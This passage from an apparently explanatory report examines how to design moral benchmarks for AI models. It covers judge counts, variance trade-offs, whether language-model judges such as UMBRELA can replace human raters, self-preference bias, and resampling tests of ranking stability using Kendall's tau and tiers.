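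Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to ratings in categories, such as toxic or not toxic. On every dataset, at least one measure could distinguish the models with a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), suggest as a rule of thumb adding items to find out whether a model matches the majority vote and adding raters to capture the range of opinions.

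An example shows why measuring absolute error requires so many judges. Suppose 60% of people would call an act wrong. One model predicts exactly that share, and another always outputs "wrong". The benchmark's makers don't know the true share, so they compare both models with the share among the judges they hired. The table gives the average error they would measure.

| Judges per scenario | Model that gives 60% | Model that always says "wrong" |
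|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

With one judge per scenario, the worse model comes first, and more scenarios of this kind would not help.

The choice of measure causes part of this problem. If the makers square the errors, a single judge gives the first model an average of 0.24 and the second 0.40, which is the right order. This works because, on any scenario, the judge's randomness adds the same expected amount to every model's squared error. So ranking models by how well they match the spread of opinion doesn't strictly require many judges per scenario, although describing the spread on a particular scenario does.

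Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) also question majority votes in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. They advise scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores when there is no objective truth, or when a mistake on an obvious case is worse than one on a borderline case. One rater per item is enough for an unbiased estimate of that average, and more raters only reduce the noise. Both conditions often apply to moral questions, so this seems a better default for them than scoring against the majority.

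Another reason the simulations favoured more ratings than Dorner and Hardt's proof did is that the simulated AI models answered each item as many times as the human panel did. A larger panel therefore also reduced the randomness in the models' answers. A benchmark's makers can reduce that randomness cheaply by repeating the prompt instead of hiring more raters.

### Different judges and ratings per scenario

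The simulations and the proof assume that each rating comes from a new person. In practice, the same people rate many items and bring the same opinions to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling people along with the ratings they gave to different items.

The comparison used two datasets. In DICES, 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The other contains 107,620 social media comments, which people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. In the table, 30% of the weaker model's answers have been changed at random. Each entry gives the best number of ratings per item at the smallest total budget that produced a significant result, followed by that budget.

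| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Tracking who gave each rating |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, absolute error | 40 per item, 1,000 in total | 100 per item, 1,000 in total |
| DICES, accuracy against the most common label | 40 per item, 5,000 in total | 40 per item, 5,000 in total |
| Toxicity, absolute error | 9 per item, 500 in total | 20 per item, 1,000 in total |
| Toxicity, accuracy against the most common label | 1 per item, 500 in total | 1 per item, 2,500 in total |

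The best number of ratings per item rose for absolute error but not for accuracy. The researchers tried no more than 100 ratings per item, so the best number for DICES may be above 100. When they changed only 20% of the weaker model's answers, accuracy on DICES gave no significant result at any budget up to 50,000 once they tracked the raters.

It would be easy to conclude that a scenario needs 100 ratings. But everyone in DICES rated everything, so the only way to include more people was to have more ratings per item. To separate the two, suppose a benchmark has n scenarios with k ratings each, and m different judges share the work equally. The variance of the estimated gap between two models is then

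S/n + J/m + R/(nk)

S measures how much the gap varies across scenarios after averaging over all possible judges. J measures how much the gap varies across judges after averaging over all possible scenarios, and is large if some judges consistently favour one of the models. R covers the remaining variation, such as a judge's unusual view of one scenario or a momentary slip.

This example uses the invented values S = 0.10, J = 0.01 and R = 0.15. In a verdict benchmark, their sum is roughly the share of scenarios on which the two models give different answers, here 26%. If ten judges divide 1,000 scenarios between them and each scenario is rated once, the variance is 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.00015 = 0.00125, and the standard error, its square root, is 0.035. All the designs in the table use 1,000 ratings.

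| Scenarios | Ratings per scenario | Different judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 5 | 200 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.046 |

Spreading the same number of ratings over 200 people instead of ten halves the standard error. Having five of the 200 rate each scenario, instead of one, then increases the error because the budget covers only a fifth as many scenarios. The last term stays at 0.00015 throughout because it depends only on the total number of ratings.

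In the last row, all ten judges rate every scenario, as in DICES. The number of judges then equals the number of ratings per scenario, and the best value for both is

√(J × total ratings / S)

That is 10 for 1,000 ratings and 32 for 10,000. In such a design, many ratings per scenario can be optimal simply because the benchmark needs more people. This probably explains part of the increase on DICES. It can't explain why 40 ratings per item were best for accuracy even when the researchers ignored who gave them. That result may have more to do with the randomness of the simulated models. On the toxicity data, each new batch brought in new raters, and one rating per comment remained best for accuracy.

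The benefit of more judges depends heavily on J. In the earlier example of two camps, model A led by 4.4 points under one camp's labels and trailed by 1.6 under the other's. If the camps are equally large, J is only 0.0009, and ten judges would do nearly as well as 200, with a standard error of 0.018 instead of 0.016.

The number needed also depends on what the benchmark is meant to show. If its makers claim only to report the opinions of these ten judges, the J term drops out and the standard error in the first row falls to 0.016. If they make a claim about all British adults, the term stays, and more scenarios can't reduce it. Ten judges would leave a standard error above 0.03 even with 100,000 scenarios. The judges also have to be a random sample of that population, since 200 people from one camp would give a precise estimate of only that camp's opinion.

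A large panel loses much of its value if a few judges supply most of the ratings. If one of 200 judges supplies half the ratings and the others share the rest equally, the J term is as large as it would be with four judges. Riley and colleagues recommend giving judges equal shares, although very unequal shares produced more stable rankings in their Chinese data. They attribute this to translators who disagreed about single documents but ranked the systems much alike overall, so it mattered little who did most of the rating.

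### Choosing the numbers

With the same invented values, if the makers want a three-point gap between two models to equal two standard errors, they need at least 45 judges, however many scenarios they have. With one rating per scenario, they need 2,000 scenarios if they have 100 judges, or about 1,430 if they have 200. For a one-point gap, they would need more than 400 judges and more than 10,000 scenarios.

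Published moral benchmarks are often much smaller. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* used five judges for 500 items. At these values, its standard error would be nearly five points, while its three strongest models scored within about a point of each other.

Deciding whether a model passes a threshold can take fewer items than measuring its score precisely. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a procedure for deciding whether a language model can stand in for human judges, recommends at least 100 items. Models that pass with 300 items usually pass with about 100, but their scores take more items to stabilize, especially on datasets where people often disagree.

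The case for rating each scenario once also assumes that new scenarios cost nothing. If obtaining a scenario costs as much as c ratings, and there are enough judges either way, the best number of ratings per scenario is about

√(c × R / S)

With the values above, this is 1 if a scenario costs as much as one rating, 4 if it costs as much as ten, and 12 if it costs as much as 100. Posts from a public forum are cheap, while scenarios with criteria written by experts, as in *MoReBench*, could be near the top of this range. Cheap scenarios also have to differ from one another, because ten rewordings of one dilemma are worth little more than the original.

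Nobody knows S, J and R before some judging is done, and they differ for each pair of models. A pilot in which 20 people all rate the same 50 scenarios would give rough estimates if its makers record who gave each rating. Few public datasets include that information. Dorner and Hardt likewise advise collecting several labels per item for a small sample first, to find out where the instructions are ambiguous and whether the judges suit the task, and then collecting one label per item for the main test set.

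## Can language models replace the human judges?

Human ratings are scarce because someone has to recruit, train and pay the people who give them. A language model can rate every answer to every scenario far more quickly and cheaply. Microsoft has used language models, together with expert human judges, for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022. Retrieval researchers disagree about whether a test collection needs human judges at all.

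### The case for replacement

The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 TREC track on systems that find passages and then write an answer from them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared human judgments of the passages with those of UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's method. UMBRELA gives a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, a query and a passage. It instructs the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, then grade it from 0 to 3.

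Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs. NIST's judges graded passages for 27 topics without help, and UMBRELA graded the same passages. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings of the runs produced by the two sets of grades.

| Measure | All 27 topics together | Average for a single topic |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 results | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG, first 100 results | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall, first 100 results | 0.93 | 0.83 |

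The tau values across all topics are about as high as those Voorhees obtained by changing the human judges. The topics were recent Bing queries that participants received only a few weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen any judgments for them. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace human judges for comparing runs in evaluations like TREC's. This result depends on averaging over topics, since tau was much lower on single topics. With random sets of nine topics, tau for the first 20 results fell to 0.77.

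The study also tested two ways of combining people with the model. Some judges saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, which cut their work by about 40%. Others also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Neither method produced a ranking noticeably closer to the unaided judges' ranking than UMBRELA's own, which suggests that the human help was not worth its cost.

However, that comparison is unfair to the human judges. UMBRELA and the unaided judges graded the same 27 topics, while the judges who had help graded other topics. Differences between topics therefore lowered the correlation only for the methods that involved people. The study also had no second human judge for any topic, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show whether UMBRELA disagreed with the judges more than another person would have.

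*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) examines 42 label sets that eight teams made with language models for the LLMJudge challenge. All of them cover the same 4,423 query-passage pairs from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track. Agreement with the human grades was low (kappa 0.06 to 0.29), but tau between the search-system rankings they produced and those from the human grades ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, and 28 of the 42 sets reached 0.9. When Parry and colleagues had people rejudge the 2019 collection, kappa with the original grades was 0.11 to 0.19 and tau was 0.88. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but the better model judges seem to have been no further from the official judges than other people would be.

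### Are model judges more lenient?

UMBRELA tends to give higher grades than people do. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reports that, on the Deep Learning track from 2019 to 2021, UMBRELA marked roughly 14% fewer passages as non-relevant than the human judges did, and at least a quarter more as perfectly relevant.

The TREC 2024 judgments show the same pattern. Both UMBRELA and the unaided judges gave the top grade to 263 passages, but UMBRELA also gave it to 384 that the judges put one grade lower. Some differences arose because UMBRELA made inferences that a judge did not accept. For a query about the Roman general Marius, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a list of clues that described him without naming him, but the judge marked it non-relevant. The judges' mistakes caused some differences too. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast",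 a judge gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent.

In the LLMJudge challenge, though, 23 of the 42 label sets contained more non-relevant passages than the human labels did. The human judges gave the top grade 377 times, while the number of top grades in the model-made label sets ranged from 0 to 1,590. UMBRELA was stricter than the human judges this time. It labelled 2,335 passages non-relevant, compared with their 2,005, and gave the top grade to 249. A model judge's leniency therefore depends on the prompt, the material and the people it is compared with, so no standard correction will remove it.

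Close agreement on individual labels doesn't guarantee the best ranking of systems either. The label set with the highest tau in the challenge, 0.95, had a kappa of only 0.18. Arabzadeh and Clarke found that asking a model to pick the better of two passages matched human preferences more often than any other method they tried, but UMBRELA's grades reproduced the ranking of systems better in all three years. Benchmark makers need to check both the labels and the ranking.

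### When a system resembles its judge

Soboroff co-wrote the TREC 2024 study, but shortly before it appeared he had argued that models should not make relevance judgments. In his view, retrieving documents and judging them are the same task, since both mean predicting which documents are relevant. An evaluation then compares one set of predictions with another that someone has declared to be the truth. A system gets a perfect score by ranking the documents the judge accepted above all others, and it loses points if it ranks a relevant document that the judge wrongly rejected above any of them.

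When a language model is the judge, a system gets the best possible score by matching that model's judgments. A better model released the following year could score lower than the old one because it would disagree with the old model's mistakes. Human judges limit scores in the same way, but matching human performance is usually the aim. Anyone who trusted the model to judge relevance could also use it as the search system, and developers already build such models into their systems.

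However, a ceiling on scores does not by itself put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scenarios with known correct answers, each with two options, and the judge is wrong on 100 of them. If a model makes E errors, and x of them are on scenarios the judge also gets wrong, the model matches the judge on 900 − E + 2x scenarios.

| Model | Errors | Errors shared with the judge | Score |
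|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 86% |
| B | 150 | 15 | 78% |
| C | 150 | 60 | 87% |
| Copy of the judge | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Model A makes half as many errors as the judge and still correctly ranks above B. But C ranks above A, despite making three times as many errors, because the judge makes 60 of the same errors. The main danger is therefore that some systems make the same mistakes as the judge.

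According to Rahmani and colleagues, Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz demonstrated this on the TREC 2024 data by building a run with the same approach that had produced the UMBRELA labels. The run consistently scored higher under those labels than under the human ones.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to the top 60 runs, reordering each run's results by UMBRELA's grades. This improved the runs according to the human labels, so a developer would have good reason to do it. But when UMBRELA also did the scoring, its agreement with the human ranking fell from a tau of 0.84 for the original runs to 0.63 for the reordered ones. Among the top 20, tau was 0.44, which means that UMBRELA and the human judges disagreed about the order of 28% of the pairs. Twelve runs had an nDCG above 0.95 according to UMBRELA, but 0.68 to 0.72 according to the human judges.

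This is an extreme case, because the runs used the same grades that later scored them. Part of the drop in tau may also have come from the runs' scores moving closer together. But a system can gain an unfair advantage without copying the judge exactly. One submitted run, which included its own model-based judge, scored 0.81 under UMBRELA and 0.63 under the human labels.

Dietz and colleagues list 14 recurring errors in the use of model judges. Several are forms of this circularity. Others include testing a judge only on old systems but assuming it will recognise the best new ones, and replacing a variety of human opinions with a single model's. They still consider model judges acceptable if researchers have recently checked them against people, have not used them to develop the systems being tested, and have measured their biases.

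### How the overall correlation hides the error

When Upadhyay and colleagues compared UMBRELA with the human judges, few of the 77 runs used a method similar to UMBRELA's. Most pairs of runs therefore included no run that resembled the judge, and tau counts every pair equally. If a judge ranked 33 systems correctly, except that it placed a system closely resembling itself first instead of 17th, tau would still be 0.94.

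A top-weighted version of tau is more sensitive to this error. For each system after the first in the judge's ranking, it calculates the share of higher-ranked systems that really are better. It averages these shares, doubles the result and subtracts 1. Each system from second to 17th place has one system wrongly ranked above it, which lowers the share most near the top, where fewer systems are ranked higher. The top-weighted tau is 0.79.

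*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions for a new benchmark that tests model judges on whole written answers instead of passages. The answers come from three 2025 TREC tracks. Each cell in the table gives the result for Llama 3.1 and then for Qwen 2.5, both language models from 2024.

| Track | Tau | Top-weighted tau |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN, reports on how credible a news article is | 0.40, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.36 |
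| RAG, answers to web queries | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.21, 0.33 |
| RAGTIME, coverage of key facts | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.47, 0.44 |

On DRAGUN, a simple formula based on length and matching words had a tau of 0.53, higher than either model's, though its top-weighted tau was lower. The RAGTIME results look better, but another Llama model produced the official scores, so the results partly measure agreement between models.

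These results don't contradict the 2024 study, because the task is harder and the models are no longer current. But free-answer moral benchmarks also require judging whole answers, and success at grading passages is weak evidence that a model can do this well.

### A model judge's own values

When a model judges search results, some of its errors come from misreading what the searcher wanted. On a contested moral scenario, the judge has to put one value ahead of another, and a single model will probably do so in much the same way each time. In the earlier variance formula, using one model for every judgment is like having a panel of one, so adding scenarios can't reduce the J term, which measures differences between judges. With the invented value of J = 0.01, that term alone gives a standard error of 10 points.

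Such bias would tend to favour models trained in similar ways to the judge. In the example of two moral camps, 30% of scenarios were contested, and model A was slightly more accurate than model B on the rest. If B comes from the same family as the judge and agrees with it on 80% of the contested scenarios, while A agrees with it on 55%, B leads by 6 points overall.

There is evidence of such favouritism in judgments of general quality. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 model judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the 12 cases where a judge assessed answers from its own model family, it favoured them by 5 to 11 points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, and smallest for safety. But people saw no difference in safety between the two answers in 95% of cases, so that criterion was hardly tested. The requests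 were everyday questions and news summaries, not moral dilemmas, so the numbers don't carry over directly.

Dietz and colleagues suggest a vote among models from several families, excluding any related to the system being tested. This should reduce self-preference but may leave errors that many models share. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best model judges agreed with each other more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On about 9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict but the human label differed. In most of these cases, the models picked a winner where the person saw a tie. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

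Judges from the same family also agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families, so leaving out a judge from the same family would not remove most of the shared errors. Only one person labelled each pair and a second reviewed the label, so some of the apparent errors may reflect the labeller's taste. But *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also suggests that models share errors, because its strongest models selected moral principles that overlapped much more with each other's selections than with people's.

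A persuasive explanation also does not show that a verdict is right. When a model judge's verdict contradicted the human label, people who read only the judge's explanation identified its verdict 87% of the time and inferred the human label only 2% of the time.

Model judges should be most reliable where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of thousands of replies in everyday dialogues, such as customer service and tutoring. The raters judged how closely a reply matched a scriptwriter's in content and style, and whether it was reasonable. A model judge's yes-or-no answers matched the people's most common rating about 76% of the time when only two of the five agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 93% when all five did. The 76% figure probably concerns content or style, because five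 yes-or-no ratings of reasonableness always include at least three that match.

None of these ratings concerned values, but the models tested on the Moral Dilemma Dataset also matched people's judgments most closely on the scenarios where people agreed. The drop in agreement on scenarios where people were split isn't entirely due to the model, since another five people might well choose a different label from the first five.

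Even random errors at these rates could nearly erase a real lead. In the earlier example, model A did better on hard scenarios and model B on easy ones. The dialogue study's error rates, 24.5% on hard scenarios and 7% on easy ones, would shrink A's lead from 5 points to 0.8 (10 × 0.51 − 5 × 0.86). If the judge's verdicts also match the views of B's developer on some contested scenarios, the order can easily reverse.

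### Uses that survive the objections

A model can check whether an answer meets a criterion that people have written, as in *MoReBench*. When people decide that a good answer should mention, say, the harm to the bullied students, they have already made the value judgment, and the model only has to check whether the answer mentions that harm. This works less well for a criterion such as "gives family loyalty its proper weight", because the model has to decide what weight is proper.

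The evidence for breaking judgments into smaller parts is encouraging but mixed. In the LLMJudge challenge, a small Llama model graded each passage on four narrower criteria, such as how precisely it answered the query, and then combined the results. Its labels had the second-highest tau, 0.95. But two methods that relied on questions or key facts written by a model were among the worst, at 0.83 and 0.87.

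Even a narrow check can be unstable. In the Auto-Judge tests, one judge used Llama 3.1 to decide whether cited documents supported each sentence. The official scores used Llama 3.3 for much the same task, yet tau between the two rankings was only 0.47, partly because the two methods combined the results differently. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some for each model being tested. They should repeat this check when the judge changes, since developers retire old models and a replacement may apply the same criteria differently.

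Models can also help choose what people should judge. The filter at TREC 2024 saved a good deal of work, but the judges never saw what it removed, so they could not recover a relevant passage that UMBRELA had rejected. Benchmark makers could guard against this by also giving people a random sample of the rejected items. For moral scenarios, they could have people judge those on which several models disagree, plus a sample of those on which the models agree, to catch mistakes all the models share.

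Soboroff thinks a model could help catch human judges' mistakes, but that it shouldn't just suggest a different label, because people tend to trust a computer's answer too much. At TREC 2024, single-topic rankings (by nDCG over the first 20 results) had a tau of 0.72 with UMBRELA's when the judges had seen its grades, compared with 0.55 when they worked alone. The two conditions covered different topics, but the higher agreement is what one would expect if the judges were deferring to the model. To discourage such deference, Dietz and colleagues propose planting wrong labels and rewarding judges who catch them. On a moral benchmark, a model could point out that a judge gave opposite verdicts on two nearly identical scenarios, without saying which verdict to change.

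Soboroff also accepts a model judge that has information the tested systems lack, such as human judgments on the same topics. Benchmark makers could train a model on one group's verdicts and use it to judge new answers by that group's standards. They would still need new human judgments occasionally, because later models may give kinds of answers the group never considered.

None of this justifies letting a model decide contested verdicts. A model is not affected by the decision in a scenario, and it doesn't represent the public. A developer could adopt a model's verdicts as its official standard, as it might adopt a written code. But the benchmark would then measure only agreement with that model, so a close copy of that model would rank first.

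## How would one build such a benchmark and test its ranking?

Suppose a team wants to compare AI models on the advice they give when family duty conflicts with honesty. *Best Practices for Test Collection Creation and Information Retrieval System Evaluation* (Sanderson and Braschler, 2009) advises starting with the purpose, because comparing rival systems, tuning one system and monitoring it over time call for different designs. The team therefore first writes down the claim its ranking must support: "On conflicts between family duty and honesty, model A's advice contains more of what British adults want from such advice than model B's does."

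The claim covers one subject and one population, and is not about which model is more moral. It also means that the judges should be a sample of British adults.

The team names the groups it will compare before any judging starts. It groups people by their values rather than by age or region, because Prolific found that demographics explain little about how people judge. Prolific is now testing whether psychological measures do better. The team gives recruits a short questionnaire on loyalty and honesty that contains none of the benchmark's scenarios, then picks 100 people who lean towards family duty and 100 who lean towards honesty. If 60% of British adults lean towards honesty, that group counts for 60% of any result about British adults as a whole.

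### Scenarios and answers

The team collects 400 scenarios from advice columns, helplines and interviews, and keeps the ones that divide people. The organisers of TREC and of CLEF, a European counterpart, used to reject topics that seemed to have too many relevant documents, to save judging time. Sanderson and Braschler warn that this may have made the collections less like real searching. Dropping scenarios because they split the judges could similarly make the benchmark less realistic.

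In one scenario, a man who has just learned he has cancer asks his daughter to tell her mother the test was clear. He wants to hide the news until after a wedding in three weeks. A short context note adds that treatment can't start for a month and that the mother is in good health. Without the note, some judges might assume the lie would delay his treatment. The note leaves open whether honesty matters more than loyalty.

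A small pilot helps find missing facts. When Parry and colleagues tried ten search topics, it was unclear whether "dog day afternoon meaning" referred to the phrase or the film, and judges from outside the United States had trouble with topics about American life.

Next, for each scenario, the team collects answers of up to 200 words from models in eight families and from three people. The word limit reduces the advantage of long answers. Two editors who don't know which model or person wrote each answer list every point the answers make, good or bad, and merge duplicates. These lists are the benchmark's pool, so including people and many model families makes the pool less likely to favor one developer's models.

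### Judging the points

Judges see the points but not the answers. They give each point a weight from −3 (makes the advice much worse) to +3 (makes it much better). Each scenario gets four judges, two from each group, so each of the 200 people judges eight scenarios. Using several judges per scenario makes sense here because each scenario takes a lot of work to prepare.

The points appear as single sentences in random order, which hides the style and layout that might reveal their source. Sanderson and Braschler recommend much the same for search results, because people tend to trust whatever a search engine puts first. Order also affects model judges. The three that Jha tested reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped positions.

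Asking each judge only for the most important point would be quicker, but the results would probably be less stable. Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, reports that TREC judges often disagreed about the best page for a topic, and that evaluations based on the best page varied widely between judges.

In the cancer scenario, one judge from each group might give these weights:

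| Point | Honesty group | Family group |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to tell the lie | +3 | −2 |
| Agree to tell the lie | −3 | +2 |
| Ask the father why he wants to wait | +2 | +2 |
| Warn that the mother may feel betrayed later | +2 | +1 |

An answer scores 1 if it makes every point with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the reverse:

score = (sum of weights of points made − sum of all negative weights) / (sum of all positive weights − sum of all negative weights)

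One answer refuses to lie and suggests asking the father why. It scores (5 + 3)/10, or 0.80, with the first judge and (0 + 2)/7, or 0.29, with the second. Another answer agrees to lie and makes the same suggestion. It scores 0.20 and 0.86. A third answer makes only the last two points and never says what the daughter should do. It scores 0.70 and 0.71, the best average of the three. To avoid rewarding evasion, the editors could add the point "gives a clear recommendation" and let the judges decide how much it matters.

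A language model can check which points an answer makes, with people rechecking a sample of its decisions for every model tested. When a new model is tested, judges need to weigh only the points not yet on the lists.

The method doesn't measure how well an answer fits together, so a muddled answer that makes every good point could still score well. The team should also have people compare some whole answers, to check that they usually prefer the one with the higher score.

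A month later, each judge weighs one randomly chosen scenario again. The team can then compare how closely judges agree with their own earlier judgments, with others in their group, and with people in other groups. If people agree across groups as much as within them, the questionnaire has not captured what divides them.

Prolific's best methods predict which of two answers a person will prefer only about 66% of the time. Prolific has not yet collected such repeats in a test–retest study, so it can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency.

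The team must also decide in advance how to handle ties and repeated judgments. Jha compared expert and crowd rankings under five rules for split votes. Four rules gave identical rankings of the six models, but the fifth moved four of the models and lowered tau to 0.47. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that choosing between two defensible rules for repeated measurements changed the results for four of eight models. In this benchmark, only a judge's first set of weights counts towards the ranking.

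### The stability test

The test adapts Voorhees's resampling method:

1. Choose whose judgments to use: the honesty group's, the family group's or everyone's.
2. Draw judges at random from each chosen group, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original group. A judge drawn twice counts twice.
3. Make a label set from the drawn judges' weights. If both groups are included, weight each by its share of the population. Leave out any scenario that no drawn judge assessed.
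4. Score all the models on this label set and rank them.
5. Record which model is ahead in each pair.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 10,000 times. For each pair, count how often each model was ahead, and divide the smaller count by 10,000 to get the swap probability.

Voorhees drew a judge separately for each topic. This version draws people and uses each person's judgments on all eight scenarios, because someone who puts honesty first in one scenario will probably do so in the others. The team must score all the models on the same draw, as in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, because separate draws would add differences unrelated to the models. To test whether the ranking would also hold on other scenarios of this kind, the team can draw scenarios at random as well as judges.

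The team then repeats the test once for each model family, deleting the points that only that family's answers supplied and rescoring every model, including the family's own. If the family's own models fall several places, the point lists depend too heavily on which models took part, and a new model would probably be at a disadvantage too.

### A small example

Suppose three judges have each weighed every scenario, and their separate label sets rank six models as follows:

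| Judge | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F |
| 2 | A C B D E F |
| 3 | B A C D F E |

Six models form 15 pairs. The first two rankings differ on one pair, so their tau is 13/15, or 0.87. The first and third differ on two pairs (tau = 0.73), and the second and third differ on three (tau = 0.60). Only A–B, B–C and E–F change order. On each of these pairs, one judge disagrees with the other two, so the swap probability is 1/3. It is zero for the other 12 pairs.

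The benchmark should therefore publish three tiers: ABC, D and EF. A, B and C share a tier because B can't be separated from either A or C, even though A ranks above C every time. Publishing the swap probabilities alongside the tiers would show readers that A always ranks above C.

For longer tables, *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule based on the range of ranks that each model occupies in most of the draws. The top model starts the first tier. Each model after it joins the current tier if at least one rank falls within its range and the range of every model already in that tier. Otherwise, it starts a new tier. In the example, A ranks first or second, B first to third, and C second or third, so all three ranges include second place. D is always fourth, and E and F each rank fifth or sixth.

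Xu and colleagues applied the rule to SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill with 500 tasks and 173 models. The top tier held 13 models when the ranges covered 80% of the draws and 29 when they covered 99%, so a team building a benchmark should choose the percentage before seeing the results. Each draw contained only 268 tasks, because ordinary resampling works poorly when models are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues resampled tasks rather than judges, but the rule for forming tiers works for either.

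*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) discusses rank ranges built from statistical tests on pairs of models. If a model in a table of 20 is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than 12, its rank is between third and eighth.

Three judges are far too few for a real benchmark. Even if 63% of the population would put C above A, there is a 5% chance that none of three randomly chosen judges would do so (0.37³). Sixty judges who all put A first would be much stronger evidence, because if at least one person in 20 disagreed, the chance of all sixty agreeing would be below 5%.

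### What tau leaves out

Tau gives a useful overall figure, but it can hide the disagreements that matter most. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, show how it relates to the chance that each pair is in the wrong order. Applied to the stability test, if the published ranking puts the more frequent winner of each pair first, then

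average tau with the published ranking = 1 − 2 × average swap probability

In the example, three pairs have a swap probability of 1/3 and the other 12 have zero, so the average swap probability is 1/15 and the average tau with ABCDEF is 0.87. Both averages could be the same in a table where all the doubt concerned the last three places.

Ferro (2017) notes in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?* that, besides the 0.9 convention, researchers often take a tau below 0.8 as a sign of noticeable change. But tau depends on which systems are in the table. If the team adds six poor models that all three judges rank last, in the same order, there are 66 pairs, and the three taus rise from 0.87, 0.73 and 0.60 to 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91. Every comparison passes the 0.9 threshold, although the judges still disagree about which model is best. If the team keeps only A, B and C, the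 taus fall to 0.33, 0.33 and −0.33.

*Problems with Kendall's Tau* (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007) concludes that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. Sampling error is another reason not to treat a cut-off as exact. When Urbano and Marrero used simulated collections to estimate how well a ranking matched the true one, their estimates of tau were off by about 0.035 on average with 50 topics, and tended to be too high. A benchmark with an estimated tau of 0.91 is therefore not clearly more stable than one with 0.89.

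Tau also weighs the bottom of the table like the top. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, proposed the top-weighted version to correct this. One of the two rankings serves as the reference, and

top-weighted tau = 2/(N − 1) × the sum, over ranks i = 2 to N, of C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

N is the number of systems. For the system at rank i in the ranking being tested, C(i) is the number of systems above it that the reference also places above it.

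With ABCDEF as the reference, swapping any two neighbours gives an ordinary tau of 0.87. The top-weighted value depends on which two they are:

| Neighbours swapped | Tau | Top-weighted tau |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| E and F | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Yilmaz and colleagues found real cases in which a ranking had a high tau but was wrong about the best systems. They ranked the TREC-7 systems using only the relevant documents found by a single manual run. The result had a tau of 0.95 with the official ranking, but the system it put first was officially 11th. The top-weighted correlation was 0.86. At TREC-8, a ranking based on a pool of only the first six documents from each run had a tau of 0.90 with the official ranking across all systems, but 0.16 among the ten best.

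The top-weighted version of tau is better when readers will use the table to choose among the best models. Ordinary tau is adequate if they mainly want to rule out weak ones, or if the whole order matters equally. Reporting both helps show where the rankings disagree, because the two values are equal on average when errors are spread evenly, and the top-weighted value is usually lower when errors cluster near the top.

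If neither ranking is the reference, as when the team compares its two groups of judges, the team should calculate the top-weighted version in both directions and average the two values. Ferro notes that the top-weighted version has no accepted threshold yet and can't handle tied systems. The team should therefore use it only as a supplement to the swap probabilities.

### What to publish

The most important thing to publish is each judge's weights, with the judge's group and an anonymous code for the judge. Others can then draw new label sets or try different groups. The team can withhold the labels until a new set of scenarios replaces the current one, so developers can't train on them. It should also get the judges' consent and keep personal details broad, since a person's moral views combined with their age and town could identify them.

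The results should include the three levels of agreement, the models' scores and tiers under each group's labels, and the swap probability of every pair. A large difference in scores does not reliably indicate a low swap probability. In the rejudging by Parry and colleagues, some pairs of systems with very different scores often swapped places, especially when one used a large language model and the other a smaller neural network.

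The top model's score also needs a correction, because the model that comes first has usually had some luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, which both scored 79.2%, were overrated by about 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than this estimated error. The simplest remedy is to score the leading models again on scenarios that weren't used to rank them.

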